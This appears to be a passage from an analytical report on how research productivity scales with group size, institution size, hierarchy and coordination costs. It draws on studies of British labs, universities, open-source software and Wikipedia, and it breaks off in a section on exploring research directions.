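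These estimates could be too high if able leaders attract more members, or too low if the data on group size contain random errors. The British papers also had 9.3 authors on average, more than the number of people in an average group, so papers written jointly by several groups may have been counted more than once. Such double counting does not seem to explain the diminishing returns, because the exponent was almost unchanged, at 0.56, for papers on which the leader was first or last author.

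There is little evidence on groups of more than about 30 people. Group size explained less than 20% of the variation in output among the British groups, so a funder can predict the effect of adding many members across many groups better than the effect of adding one to a particular group. If recruits to Canada's programme published at the British rates and existing leaders had time to supervise them, 400 postdocs would add about 1,400 papers over five years and 600 doctoral students would add about 900.

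## Does a larger institution produce more per researcher?

A research group's output per person falls as the group grows, because one leader's papers are averaged over more people. An institution usually grows by adding whole groups, each with its own leader, so its output per person need not fall. A hundred British biology groups of average size would have about 730 people and publish about 2,200 papers in five years. Two hundred such groups would have twice as many people and publish twice as many papers, so output would stay at about three papers per person.

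An institution's size therefore changes output per person only if its groups help or hinder one another. Groups can share expensive instruments and find collaborators nearby, but they also compete for space and need a larger administration.

### Papers keep pace with researchers

*The emergence of heterogeneous scaling in research institutions* (Burghardt, He and colleagues, 2021) examines nearly ten million papers in computer science, physics, mathematics and sociology. The papers date from 1800 to 2018 and come from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that links authors to their employers. Each field had between 12,300 and 16,700 institutions, including universities, companies, government laboratories and national academies. An institution's size was the number of people who had ever published from it, and its output was the number of papers with at least one of its researchers as an author.

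When Burghardt and colleagues compared all the institutions in a given year, the scaling exponent for papers was almost exactly 1.0 in every field, so papers per researcher did not depend on size. When they followed each institution as it grew, the exponents again centred on 1.0, but papers per researcher rose slightly at some institutions and fell at others. To test whether this variation was only noise, they built an artificial dataset in which every institution had the same exponent and only the random scatter differed. The exponents estimated from the real data varied more than those estimated from the artificial data, so institutions seem to respond differently to growth.

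The way they measured size makes constant returns more likely to appear. An institution grows in these data only when a new person publishes, so hiring people who never publish would not count as growth. A joint paper also counts in full for every institution on it, which favours institutions with many outside collaborators. Even around 2000, when coverage was best, most records lacked an author, an affiliation or a date. Burghardt and colleagues argue that if these gaps had favoured large institutions, papers per researcher would not have been so similar across institutions of different sizes. But such gaps could also have hidden a real decline in papers per researcher as institutions grew.

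### Collaborations grow faster than size

Burghardt and colleagues counted a collaboration whenever two people had written a paper together. The number of collaborations grew with an average exponent of about 1.2, so an institution that doubled in size had about 2.3 times as many, or 15% more per researcher. Exponents for single institutions ranged from about 0, where growth brought no new collaborations, to about 2. An exponent of 2 is the limit for a large institution, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the headcount. For example, 100 people can form 4,950 pairs, and 200 people can form 19,900.

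The extra collaborations seem to come from larger teams, since papers per researcher did not rise. In physics, an institution that doubled in size had about 15% more authors on each paper. The number of pairs grows faster than the team, since three authors make three pairs and six make 15. Larger teams also lengthen individual publication lists, so comparing those lists would probably make large institutions look more productive.

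It isn't clear that the extra collaborations improve the research. In physics and sociology, institutions whose collaborations grew faster had slightly more influential papers, but the correlations were weak (0.09 to 0.27), and in computer science and mathematics they were not significant. Collaboration may also result from productivity. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) found that researchers with 1% more papers had about 1.3% more coauthors on average, but the number of coauthors predicted the number of papers much less well. If productive people attract collaborators, an institution will not necessarily get more research by arranging more collaborations.

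### How some institutions become so large

Some institutions have fewer than ten researchers in a field, and others have thousands. Burghardt and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a simple model, in which an urn holds balls of many colours. Each colour represents an institution, and the balls represent its resources. The model repeats these steps:

1. Draw a ball at random. The institution with that colour hires the next researcher.
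2. Put the ball back and add four more of the same colour, because hiring brings resources and prestige.
3. If nobody had drawn that colour before, also add three balls in entirely new colours. These represent institutions that can now come into being, much as the University of California, Davis, grew out of Berkeley.

An institution with ten hires has 41 balls and one with a hundred has 401, so the larger one is nearly ten times as likely to hire the next researcher. Under a separate rule for collaborations, each recruit starts by working with one random colleague and one random outsider, and may then work with those two people's collaborators, with a probability that depends on the institution.

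In this model, the number of institutions grows with the square root of the number of researchers. A field with four times as many researchers has about twice as many institutions, and they are about twice as large on average. The exponents in the data were close to the model's 0.5, ranging from 0.50 in physics to 0.62 in sociology. However, Burghardt and colleagues chose the number of added balls to match the data, so the match doesn't confirm the model.

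The urn model does not include productivity. Large institutions attract most of the recruits because they are already large, and a few become very large even though their researchers are no better than anyone else's. Burghardt and colleagues call this an "economy of scale", but they mean that large institutions add people faster and offer more collaborators. A university's growth is therefore poor evidence that it uses researchers well.

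### Evidence from Italy and the United States

Italy offers an unusually fair test of whether larger universities produce more per researcher. From 2004 to 2008, its government funded universities largely according to their size and activities, set salaries by rank and seniority, and gave professors the same teaching load. Larger universities therefore had little advantage in recruiting, and additional staff came with a proportional share of other resources. In *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity*, Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo studied 39,508 scientists at 77 universities over this period. They measured productivity by citations per scientist, adjusting for subject and dividing each paper's citations among its coauthors.

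In the 124 fields where differences in researchers' quality could not explain an effect of size, productivity rose with size in 18 and had no significant link with size in the other 106.

The test could detect only large effects. For each field, Abramo and colleagues classed universities as small or large, and as having low or high productivity. In numerical analysis, 13 of the 23 large universities had high productivity, compared with 10 of the 24 small ones (57% against 42%). A difference of this size could easily arise by chance among 47 universities. In organic chemistry, 15 of 24 large universities had high productivity, compared with 9 of 24 small ones, and this was enough to count as increasing returns. The threshold was lenient, and chance alone would produce about six positive results in 124 fields. Some of the 18 positive results are therefore probably flukes, and the test may also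 have missed moderate gains in some of the other 106 fields.

"Size" in the Italian study also means the number of scientists a university employs in one narrow field. The average field had about 216 scientists nationwide, or about five at each university if 45 universities were active in it. The results therefore compare, for example, a university that has three organic chemists with one that has ten. In organic chemistry, productivity was higher in the second-smallest quarter of universities than in the smallest. Abramo and colleagues had expected any gain to stop after the first few researchers, because scientists who lack colleagues at their own university can collaborate with people elsewhere.

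The American data that seem to favour larger universities measure money rather than research output. Taylor and colleagues estimated how research funding and faculty numbers grow with student enrolment, their measure of university size. The table gives the exponents with their margins of error.

| | Public research universities | Private research universities | State colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 1.52 ± 0.31 | 1.75 ± 0.61 | 0.89 ± 0.27 |
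| Research revenue | 1.29 ± 0.23 | 1.94 ± 0.49 | 0.65 ± 0.10 |
| Number of faculty | 1.16 ± 0.09 | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 0.88 ± 0.04 |

A public research university with twice as many students has about 2.4 times the research revenue, but it also has about 2.2 times the faculty, so revenue per faculty member is only about 9% higher, which is within the margin of error. The gain at private research universities is about 69%, but this group has only 102 universities, and some of them run very large research centres that teach no students.

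Research revenue is a doubtful measure of output. A grant pays for research that a university hasn't done yet, and well-known universities may win more grants regardless of how productive they are. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imprecise. When they looked at funding from the National Science Foundation, a major American research funder, its relationship with size was very uncertain.

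### Data envelopment analysis and the older studies

Most of the older research on this question uses data envelopment analysis, a method that compares each university with the best performers in the sample. Suppose that three universities have the following staff and output:

| University | Researchers | Papers a year | Score if returns are constant | Score if returns can vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
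| A | 10 | 10 | 50% | 100% |
| B | 20 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| C | 40 | 60 | 75% | 100% |

If returns are constant, A and C should be able to match B's two papers per researcher. A publishes half that many, so it scores 50%, and C publishes three-quarters, so it scores 75%. The method then compares each university only with others of its own size or with mixtures of smaller and larger ones, and all three score 100%. The difference between a university's two scores is the loss from being the wrong size, so A is too small and C is too large. Real studies can include several inputs and outputs, such as staff, equipment, papers and graduates.

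A single data error can change the result. If B had actually published 20 papers, C would set the standard and appear to be the ideal size. A review by AI Impacts lists other weaknesses. The results depend on which inputs and outputs the analyst includes, and statistical tests are difficult, so it's hard to tell a real effect from noise. The method also rates at least one university as fully efficient, even if all of them are wasteful. Abramo and colleagues rejected the method partly because it does not allow for a university that gains from growth while small and then has constant returns at every larger size.

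The university studies in the review disagree about returns to scale. Returns were constant for economics research at British universities, but for economics and business research at Dutch universities they varied with each university's specialisation. Four other studies, which counted teaching as well as research, found roughly constant returns at most Australian and English universities, decreasing returns on average at American ones, and, at one Taiwanese university, increasing returns in the five departments that lost most from being the wrong size. The American result may be compatible with the figures from Taylor and colleagues, who treat research money as a sign of output, whereas an efficiency study may count it as a cost.

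The two studies of countries found more evidence that size helps. One found increasing returns in more than two-thirds of its countries, and the other found them for economics research in every country except the United States. AI Impacts suggests this may be because a country avoids the bureaucracy of a single large university, and because national figures include some research done outside universities. Small countries may also publish less per researcher because they are poorer or because databases omit their journals.

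Countries can show increasing returns even if the research elasticity is below 1, because these studies can credit two countries for the same discovery. Two studies are too few to establish a general rule about countries, and AI Impacts calls its conclusions preliminary and its literature search incomplete.

### Scientists who change institutions

Institutions differ greatly in output per researcher, but size explains little of the difference. In *Where Discovery Happens*, Chandra and Xu (2025) asked how much of this difference institutions cause and how much reflects the people they hire. Their working paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, covers 563,620 papers in 15 life-science journals. They divided credit for each paper among its first two and last two authors, giving more weight to highly cited papers and influential journals. Harvard and Stanford accounted for over 8% of the world's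 output by this measure, largely because they employ so many scientists. Many smaller institutions also had highly productive researchers.

Chandra and Xu relied on scientists who changed employers. Suppose the average scientist produces one unit of research a year at institution A and two units at institution B. If the institutions cause the whole difference, someone who moves from A to B should double their output. If the difference is entirely due to the scientists, the move should change nothing. Their basic equation can be simplified to

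change in log output = θ × (average log output at B − average log output at A)

where θ is the fraction of the gap that a newcomer closes.

Chandra and Xu estimated θ from 25,845 scientists in the United States who had moved once. It stayed near zero for the ten years before the move and was between 0.5 and 0.6 from about two years after it. They therefore attribute 50% to 60% of the difference in output to the institution. When the difference is measured in logarithms, closing 50% to 60% of a twofold gap raises output by about 41% to 52%.

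Scientists who moved to more productive institutions closed 60% to 80% of the gap, while those who moved to less productive ones closed 30% to 50%. Chandra and Xu suggest that people learn better techniques at a productive institution and keep them when they leave.

Highly productive colleagues seem to account for much of the effect. *The impact of unproductive and top researchers on overall university research performance* (2018) found that the productivity of Italian universities rose linearly with their share of top professors. Part of this rise is arithmetic, since the top professors' own work raises the average. Studying newcomers avoids this problem. Chandra and Xu defined "stars" as the top 5% of researchers at each institution and recalculated the gap using only the stars' output. Newcomers then closed about 40% of it, which Chandra and Xu interpret as about two-thirds of the institution's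 effect.

The two-thirds figure is less certain than the main result. Stars come with laboratories, students and equipment, and an institution that can afford all of these will probably also attract more stars. The estimate has also changed a great deal. An earlier draft, *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery* (Chandra and Xu, 2024), attributed 40% to 50% of the difference in productivity to institutions, and only 20% to 25% of that effect to stars.

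### Doubts about the effect of moving

The main estimate would be too high if scientists whose careers were already improving tended to move to better institutions. Chandra and Xu found no sign of this in publications before the move. But those publications would not show whether a scientist got a better job because of a promising unpublished result and then published it there. A scientist who moves to a famous university may also get more papers into leading journals because of its prestige, without doing better research. Summarizing the study in *Recent Research*, Coughter points to evidence that an institution's reputation influences who gets published, cited and funded.

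Extra staff may also be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that professors at elite universities publish more mainly because they have larger groups. A leader who moves to such a university and gains four postdocs may well publish more, but it would take four more people to produce the extra papers. Output per leader would then rise by much more than output per researcher.

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compared academics who moved with similar colleagues who stayed in the same department, and found average effects on productivity and citations close to zero. This need not contradict Chandra and Xu, because an average over all moves combines gains from moves to more productive institutions with losses from moves to less productive ones. The typical mover in Chandra and Xu's data went to an institution that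 was about 9% less productive, so their estimate would predict an average loss of only about 5%.

The size of the effect also depends on the kind of output. Chandra and Xu report that Lerner and colleagues used a similar method but measured research by its use in patents, and attributed only about a fifth of the variation between universities to the universities themselves.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of an institution's size. Chandra and Xu compared moves to cities with many scientists at other institutions and moves to cities with few, and found about the same effect. They also found that institutions with larger total research budgets tended to improve newcomers' output more. But a total budget can be large because an institution has many researchers or because it spends a lot on each one, so this correlation can't show which matters.

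### What growth buys

Burghardt and colleagues' results suggest that an institution that doubles its number of researchers will publish about twice as many papers. It will probably have larger teams and more collaborations per person, and a large private American university may also attract more research money. There is no good reason to expect more papers per researcher, except perhaps in fields where the institution previously had only a handful of staff, and no good evidence that researchers in large institutions generally publish less.

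A funder choosing between two equally able scientists should therefore care more about how productive their institutions are than about how large those institutions are. Chandra and Xu also recommend giving general institutional funding to the most productive institutions. This is riskier because their estimates describe individual scientists joining an institution that stays much the same, and rapid expansion could change the institution.

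Suppose an institution has 100 researchers who produce two units each, and it hires 100 more from places where they produced one unit each. If the newcomers close 55% of the gap, they will produce about 1.46 units each, and the institution's average will fall to 1.73. If the advantage comes from working among productive colleagues, the next recruits will gain less. The institution could avoid this by hiring more stars, which is one aim of Canada's research chairs. But Chandra and Xu found some evidence that stars' coauthors publish less after the stars leave.

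## What do management and coordination cost as an organisation grows?

A research group rarely grows beyond about 100 people. Companies direct much larger workforces through layers of managers, but most large research organisations are collections of independent groups. Germany's Max Planck Society has about 7,500 researchers in a few hundred groups. Research groups may stay small partly because directing people and coordinating their work takes more of everyone's time as a group grows.

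Management overhead is the share of working time spent on directing, reporting and administering. Coordination cost is the time and errors that come from dividing work, communicating and combining the results. In studies that compare headcount with the number of papers, both appear only as lower output per person, so they can't show which matters more or how to reduce either.

### The arithmetic of a hierarchy

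In the simplest hierarchy, every supervisor directs the same number of people, s, which is their span of control. One leader directs s people, each of them directs s more, and so on for L levels, counting the leader as the first. The headcount is

1 + s + s² + … + s^(L−1) = (s^L − 1)/(s − 1)

A professor might direct two postdocs, who each direct two doctoral students, who each direct two undergraduates. This group has 15 people in four levels, with a span of two.

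| Span | Levels | Headcount | Supervisors | Supervisors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 156 | 31 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 781 | 156 | 20% |
| 10 | 4 | 1,111 | 111 | 10% |

It is easy to forget the division by s − 1, which would turn 40 people into 80 and 781 into 3,124.

Everyone except the leader has one supervisor, and each supervisor has s subordinates, so the number of supervisors is (headcount − 1)/s. In a large hierarchy, their share of the headcount is close to 1/s, however many levels it has. If each supervisor has five subordinates, adding a fifth level increases the group from 156 people to 781, but the share of supervisors stays at about 20%. The number of supervisors therefore can't explain why research groups stop growing at about 100 people, even if supervisors did no research.

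The number of people a manager directs varies a good deal in real companies. *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations* (Lera and Sornette, 2019) cites a description of large American companies in which a vice-president directs eight or nine senior directors, middle managers direct as few as three people, and supervisors at the bottom lead eight to 14 employees. There are six steps from the vice-president to an ordinary employee.

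### What gets lost between levels

Extra levels make an organisation less effective mainly because information has to pass through them. A leader's plan reaches the bottom through people who may misunderstand it, delay it or prefer a plan of their own. If each step preserved 90% of what the leader intended, 53% would be left after the six steps in the large companies.

This loss can be turned into a scaling exponent. One more level multiplies the headcount by about s, but each person's useful output falls to q times what it was, so total output grows by a factor of s × q. The exponent a must satisfy s^a = s × q, which gives

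a = 1 + ln q / ln s

| Span | q = 0.95 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With a span of five and a q of 0.9, an organisation that grows from 31 people to 781 adds two levels, and its output per person falls by 19%. Wider spans reduce the loss because the same number of people needs fewer levels. In 1967, the economist Oliver Williamson used a cumulative loss of this kind to explain why firms don't grow without limit.

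Nobody seems to have measured q for research groups, but it probably matters little for a university. Burghardt and colleagues found that papers per researcher were much the same in small and large institutions, whereas a loss at every level would have made the figure lower in the large ones. This is probably because group leaders choose the research topics, rather than the university's president, so a plan passes through only the two or three levels inside a group. The loss would matter much more in a centrally directed project with thousands of staff.

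### Passing hard problems upwards

In a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up a hierarchy to a smaller number of people who know more. This avoids the waste of teaching everyone to solve rare problems, but each question takes up some of an expert's time.

Suppose each member of a research group meets 20 problems a week, solves 90% of them alone and takes the other two to the leader, who spends an hour on each. A leader with 20 hours a week for these problems can support ten members. If members solved 95% alone, the leader could support 20, but if they solved only 60%, the leader could support just two or three. Researchers tend to meet problems that nobody in their group has seen before, which may be why a professor directs fewer people than a supermarket manager does. The same limit would apply to a person directing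 AI systems.

A middle level helps if it can solve most of the problems that juniors bring to it. Suppose the group has 40 junior members who each solve 90% of their problems, and four senior postdocs who can solve three-quarters of the rest. The juniors bring the postdocs 80 problems a week, which takes each postdoc 20 hours, or half of a 40-hour week. The postdocs pass 20 problems to the leader, who has just enough time for them. The leader can now support 40 juniors instead of ten. The arrangement fails if the postdocs know little more than the juniors, because most problems then take up both a postdoc's time and the leader's.

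### Coordination between equals

People at the same level also need to talk to each other. A team of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose every pair spends half an hour a week coordinating and everyone works a 40-hour week.

| Team size | Hours each member spends coordinating | Hours left for the whole team |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 355 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 610 |
| 40 | 19.5 | 820 |
| 60 | 29.5 | 630 |
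| 81 | 40 | 0 |

Each recruit adds to an organisation's working time until it has about 40 people, though each adds less than the one before. Beyond that size, each recruit takes up more of their colleagues' time than they contribute.

This is one argument for Brooks's law, which states that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks proposed the law in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book on managing software projects. Adding people is especially harmful when a project is late, because newcomers take up the time of those who know the work, and there may not be enough time left to benefit from the newcomers' help. The law does not imply that a project would have done better with a small team from the start.

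The table also assumes that every pair of people must talk, but few teams need that. How quickly coordination grows in practice depends on how closely people's tasks are connected.

### Opposite results from open-source software

Open-source programmers work in public, and the hosting site GitHub records each change (a "commit") to a project's code. Researchers can therefore compare a project's output each week with the number of people working on it.

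Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 software projects with between five and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared the number of commits in each period with the number of developers who made them. Output grew as the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as much. The effect was weaker in projects with more than 30 to 40 developers in total.

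Sornette and colleagues offered two explanations. One commit may prompt others, for instance when someone fixes a bug in it. Alternatively, a few developers do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. The second explanation doesn't require anyone to benefit from having colleagues. It seems too weak for the Apache web server, the project they examined most closely. It predicts an exponent of about 1.1 from the spread of individual contributions, but the measured value is about 1.5.

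Two years later, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found the reverse in 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 developers. They measured output as the number of characters changed in a week and counted anyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days as a team member. Output per member was proportional to team size to the power of −0.86, so a team twice as large produced only about 10% more in total. Maillart and Sornette (2016) summarise and dispute this study in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*.

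Maillart and Sornette replied that most projects in the earlier study had fewer than 50 contributors, so the two results might both be right. They also objected to using averages, because a few very productive people can dominate them.

Both studies measured team size in ways that could have produced their results even if size had no effect. Suppose ten developers average 0.2 commits each in a quiet five-day period and two each just before a release. If they make commits at random moments, about 1.8 of them will be active in the quiet period and about 8.6 in the busy one. Commits rise tenfold and active developers less than fivefold, which gives an exponent of about 1.5 even though the team has the same ten members throughout.

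The 295-day rule can make developers appear less productive as a team grows, even when they are not. Suppose ten developers make 100 commits a week between them, and 90 other people each contribute one small correction over the next 295 days. The team now counts as 100 people, but the newcomers add only about two commits a week in total. Output per member therefore falls from ten commits a week to about one, although the original ten are as productive as before. Scholtes and colleagues still found decreasing returns after removing people who had made only one commit, but someone who made two would have counted as a team member for most of a year.

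Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, applied each study's method to the other's projects. The choice of projects explained part of the disagreement, but differences in measurement explained more. To reproduce the 2014 results, they had to average only over periods with a highly significant link between team size and output, which leaves out periods when the link was close to zero. The 2016 results depended heavily on the first few days of each project's history.

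Later work supports decreasing returns, at least for large teams. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 projects with more than 100,000 developers in total, chosen to cover the whole range of team sizes. They used eight measures of productivity and found a strong negative link between team size and output per member. According to Gut and Goldman, the same data showed slightly increasing returns in teams of fewer than 20. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the analysis with four different software tools and found a negative link with each.

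Gote and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in how developers collaborate. Productivity was lower where developers more often edited their colleagues' code, and such edits may be more common in large teams. A programmer has to understand a colleague's code before changing it, so coordination can take time even when the two never speak.

The decline may be smaller among paid staff. Gut and Goldman describe a study of commercial software projects that found neither increasing nor decreasing returns in most cases. A company decides who joins a project, whereas a popular open-source project attracts many people who contribute very little. Research groups also choose their members, so a laboratory would probably lose less by growing than the open-source exponents imply.

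### Discussion and administration on Wikipedia

Wikipedia records how its editors coordinate as well as what they produce. *What makes Individual I's a Collective We* (Yoon, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats each article as a project and counts everyone who has ever edited it. It measures coordination between equals by the length of the article's discussion page and the number of reverts, where one editor undoes another's work. It measures supervision by counting edits from administrators, who have special powers, and from bots, programs that enforce rules automatically.

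| Activity | Scaling exponent | Change per contributor when contributors double |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 1.0 | about 0% |
| Discussion and reverts | 1.3 | +23% |
| Administrators' edits | 0.9 | −7% |
| Bots' edits | 0.7 | −19% |

Edits grow in proportion to the number of contributors, but reverts grow faster, so the share of edits that are undone rises. The fitted formulas imply that contributors undo about 7% of edits on an article with 100 contributors, 14% with 1,000 and 29% with 10,000. At about 640,000 contributors, they would undo every edit, but no article is anywhere near that size.

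Yoon and colleagues explain the exponents by the way contributors form modules, which are clusters of people who interact mostly with one another. With N contributors, the number of modules grows as N^0.7, so the average module has about N^0.3 people. If any two people in a module might disagree, disputes in each module grow with the square of its size, or N^0.6. Multiplying by the number of modules gives N^1.3, the rate at which discussion grows. The number of administrators and bots grows almost in proportion to the number of modules, which suggests that supervision depends more on the number of modules than on the number of people.

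The explanation is plausible, but the match with the data is weak evidence for it. Yoon and colleagues used the exponent of 1.3 to infer how densely people interact within modules, instead of measuring it, so the model was bound to reproduce that number.

Controversy could also explain some of the growth in discussion. The article on George W. Bush, the largest in the study, attracted many editors and many arguments because its subject was controversial. The exponent for discussion pages was about 1.5 for history and for philosophy and religion, but only about 1.1 for mathematics. Mathematicians can settle many disagreements with a proof, a kind of test historians may not have. A scientific field with agreed ways of checking results may therefore need less extra discussion as it grows than the Wikipedia average suggests.

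### Work across universities

Coordination becomes harder when members of a team work in different places. Adams, Black and colleagues (2005), in *Scientific teams and institutional collaborations*, include this cost in a model of how scientists choose a team. A research budget R must cover the wages of n people and a coordination cost F, and both R and F depend on the distance D between team members:

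R(D) = wage × n + F(D)

A team whose members are farther apart can attract more money, for instance from a funder that supports international projects, but each additional mile brings in less than the one before. The best distance is the point where a little more would raise coordination costs by as much as it raises funding. If communication becomes cheaper, the best distance increases.

Across 2.4 million papers from 110 leading American universities between 1981 and 1999, the average number of authors per paper grew by about 50%, collaboration between American universities more than doubled, and collaboration with foreign institutions rose fivefold. The average distance between collaborating universities grew by 3.5% a year in the 1980s and 4.5% a year in the 1990s. Adams and colleagues suggest that early computer networks made it easier to collaborate at a distance. Cheaper air travel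 or new funding rules could have had a similar effect, and the study doesn't directly measure how much effort coordination took.

For teams of a given size, universities that collaborated more with other leading universities or with foreign institutions published fewer papers but received more citations. The lower number of papers may result from how Adams and colleagues counted them rather than from coordination. They divided the credit for joint papers between universities, so a university that writes more of its papers with outsiders will have a lower total even if its researchers work just as efficiently. As in the study of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the extra citations may come partly from the choice of projects.

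### Flat and hierarchical teams

Hierarchy may also affect what kind of research a team does. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) measured hierarchy by the share of a paper's authors who play leading roles. A ten-author paper with five leaders is flat by this measure, and one with a single leader is tall. Few papers state who did what, so the researchers inferred the roles for most of their 16.4 million papers.

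Tall teams produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers had more short-term citations but less long-term influence. Hierarchy was also associated with higher productivity for those at the top and lower productivity for those beneath them. A funder who judged a tall team by its leader's publications would therefore overestimate how well the team as a whole worked.

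These differences also appeared when Xu and colleagues compared the same person's work in flat and tall teams of the same size, so differences between people don't explain them, though differences between projects might. Testing a known drug on thousands of patients takes one plan and many people to carry it out, while a new theory may need several people to contribute ideas. The drug trial would have a tall team and produce a less novel paper, but giving more team members leading roles would not make the trial more original.

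*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) also found that flatter teams had more impact. It measured hierarchy partly by how long each author had been publishing. It cites earlier work suggesting that flat structures suit complex and changing tasks, while hierarchy can help with stable and predictable ones. A laboratory could therefore need both, perhaps a flat team to choose experiments and a hierarchy to run them.

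*Not Just Large* (2026) used 150,817 papers with statements of each author's contribution and found that tall teams dominate research in East Asia, although teams have become flatter in every country studied. It warns that adding lead authors can mean sharing the thinking or sharing the management, and that the two may affect innovation differently. Giving several people management duties could leave less time for research without producing more ideas.

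### Modules, written rules and support staff

The best-supported remedy is to divide the work into modules, so that most people need to coordinate with only a few others. An organisation of 1,000 people has 499,500 possible pairs. If it forms 100 groups of ten and only the leaders talk across groups, the number falls to 9,450, with 4,500 pairs within groups and 4,950 between leaders. Each leader still has 99 others to talk to. Putting the groups into ten divisions, each with one representative who talks to the other divisions, reduces the total to 4,995 pairs, or about five per person.

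Lera and Sornette show that coordination cost grows with the square of headcount if everyone must talk to everyone, but only with headcount to the power of 4/3 if an organisation divides into groups of the best size. With further layers of groups, it grows almost in proportion to headcount. In one version of their model, output per person is highest in an organisation of about 15 people, split into two teams. Output per person is about a third lower in very large organisations, but does not fall further as they grow.

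The figure of 15 shouldn't guide a real laboratory, because it assumes that each team's output, before losses to coordination, grows as its size to the power of 1.5. That assumption draws on the disputed results from open-source software. Lera and Sornette can also produce spans from two to 20 by changing how productive each level is and how much output it loses to coordination, so real spans in this range are only modest support for their model. But the saving from groups requires only that people in different groups can work without talking to each other.

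Research can't always be divided into independent parts. A team can divide the search for a drug among chemists who test different compounds, but they may all have to change course when one of them finds a promising compound. If the work is divided badly between groups, they must either coordinate more or discover too late that their results don't fit together. Programmers who edit each other's code are less productive, which suggests that dividing work well is worth some effort, although those programmers weren't assigned to projects at random.

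Written rules can replace some discussion when the same questions keep coming up. On Wikipedia, the pages that answer frequently asked questions grow more slowly than the number of contributors, so one settled answer can serve many people. Bots apply simple rules with little human effort. Yoon and colleagues cite what happened when ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism, broke down as evidence that such bots save human editors work. In a laboratory, shared file formats and standard procedures for experiments could also replace some discussion.

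The evidence that rules reduce disagreement is weaker. In simple comparisons, articles with more bot activity than their size would predict did not have fewer reverts. Yoon and colleagues found a trade-off only when they used principal component analysis, which splits data into separate patterns. In the first pattern, all forms of coordination rose together, probably because some topics are more contentious. In the second, supervision rose as discussion and reverts fell. But when everything moves in the same direction in the first pattern, the second must contain opposing movements. Almost any data would therefore have shown some trade-off, so the only informative result is which forms of coordination moved in opposite directions.

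Support staff could reduce the time researchers spend on administration. A survey that Yoon and colleagues cite found that university faculty spend about 45% of their working week on meetings, emails, scheduling, planning and administrative tasks. If support staff did a third of this work, the time left for research and teaching would rise by 27%, from 55% of the week to 70%. One full-time assistant working at the same speed as the professors could do this for six or seven of them. However, the 45% average doesn't show whether professors in large departments spend more time on administration than those in small ones, and some of that time goes on decisions that an assistant couldn't make.

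Brooks recommended a more ambitious version for software, which he compared to a surgical team. A few specialists write most of the code, and everyone else helps them work faster. Gut and Goldman describe a study of small open-source projects that seems to support this. It measured how evenly people shared the work by an effective team size, 2^H, where

H = −Σ f × log₂ f

and f is each person's share of the work. Ten people who contribute equally have an effective size of ten. If one does 82% of the work and the others do 2% each, the effective size is about 2.4. Projects with a smaller effective size tended to be more productive.

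This doesn't show that other teams should copy the arrangement. An exceptionally productive programmer both raises a project's output and does a larger share of its work, so the same result could appear even if the helpers made no difference. The evidence from laboratories is no stronger, since Cook and colleagues found that technicians had no detectable effect on the number of papers a British biology group published. A university could test support staff more directly by randomly assigning assistants to groups and comparing the groups' output over several years.

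## When do more researchers explore more ideas?

A better-run laboratory gets more done on the problems it has already chosen, but new researchers can also try problems and methods that nobody else is working on. This is called exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means continuing in directions already known to produce results. Doubling the number of researchers won't necessarily double the exploration, because newcomers may choose the same directions as everyone else or have similar ideas.

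### Researchers who choose the same direction

Suppose a field has K equally good directions, and each of N researchers picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. The chance that one researcher misses a given direction is 1 − 1/K, so the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − 1/K)^N. On average, the number of directions with at least one researcher is

K × [1 − (1 − 1/K)^N]

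The table shows the results for 100 directions.

| Researchers | Directions covered | Chance that the next researcher picks a new one | Extra coverage from 1% more researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 0.95% |
| 50 | 39 | 61% | 0.77% |
| 100 | 63 | 37% | 0.58% |
| 200 | 87 | 13% | 0.31% |
| 500 | 99 | 0.7% | 0.03% |

The first 100 researchers cover 63 of the 100 directions, and the next 100 add only 23. If researchers could agree on who does what, 100 of them would cover every direction. The loss from overlap depends on how many researchers there are per direction. With 1,000 directions, 200 researchers would cover 181 even without agreement.

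If a field's pace depended only on coverage, the last column of the table would give its research elasticity λ. Duplication could then make λ almost any value between 0 and 1, and λ would fall as the field became more crowded.

Duplication gets worse when some directions are fashionable. Suppose half of the 100 researchers choose among ten popular directions and the other half choose among the remaining 90. They cover only 48 directions instead of 63. The extra people in popular directions can still be useful, since one may succeed where another fails.

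### When only the best result counts

Sometimes a field mainly needs one very good result, such as the most effective vaccine. Extra attempts then help only if one of them beats the best result so far, and how often that happens depends on how rare excellent results are.

If quality has an exponential tail, each additional unit of quality makes a result rarer by the same factor. The best of N attempts then has an expected quality of about ln N + 0.58, in units of the average result's quality. With a heavy tail of index 2, a result twice as good is only four times as rare, and the expected quality of the best result grows roughly as the square root of N.

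| Attempts | Expected best, exponential tail | Expected best, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
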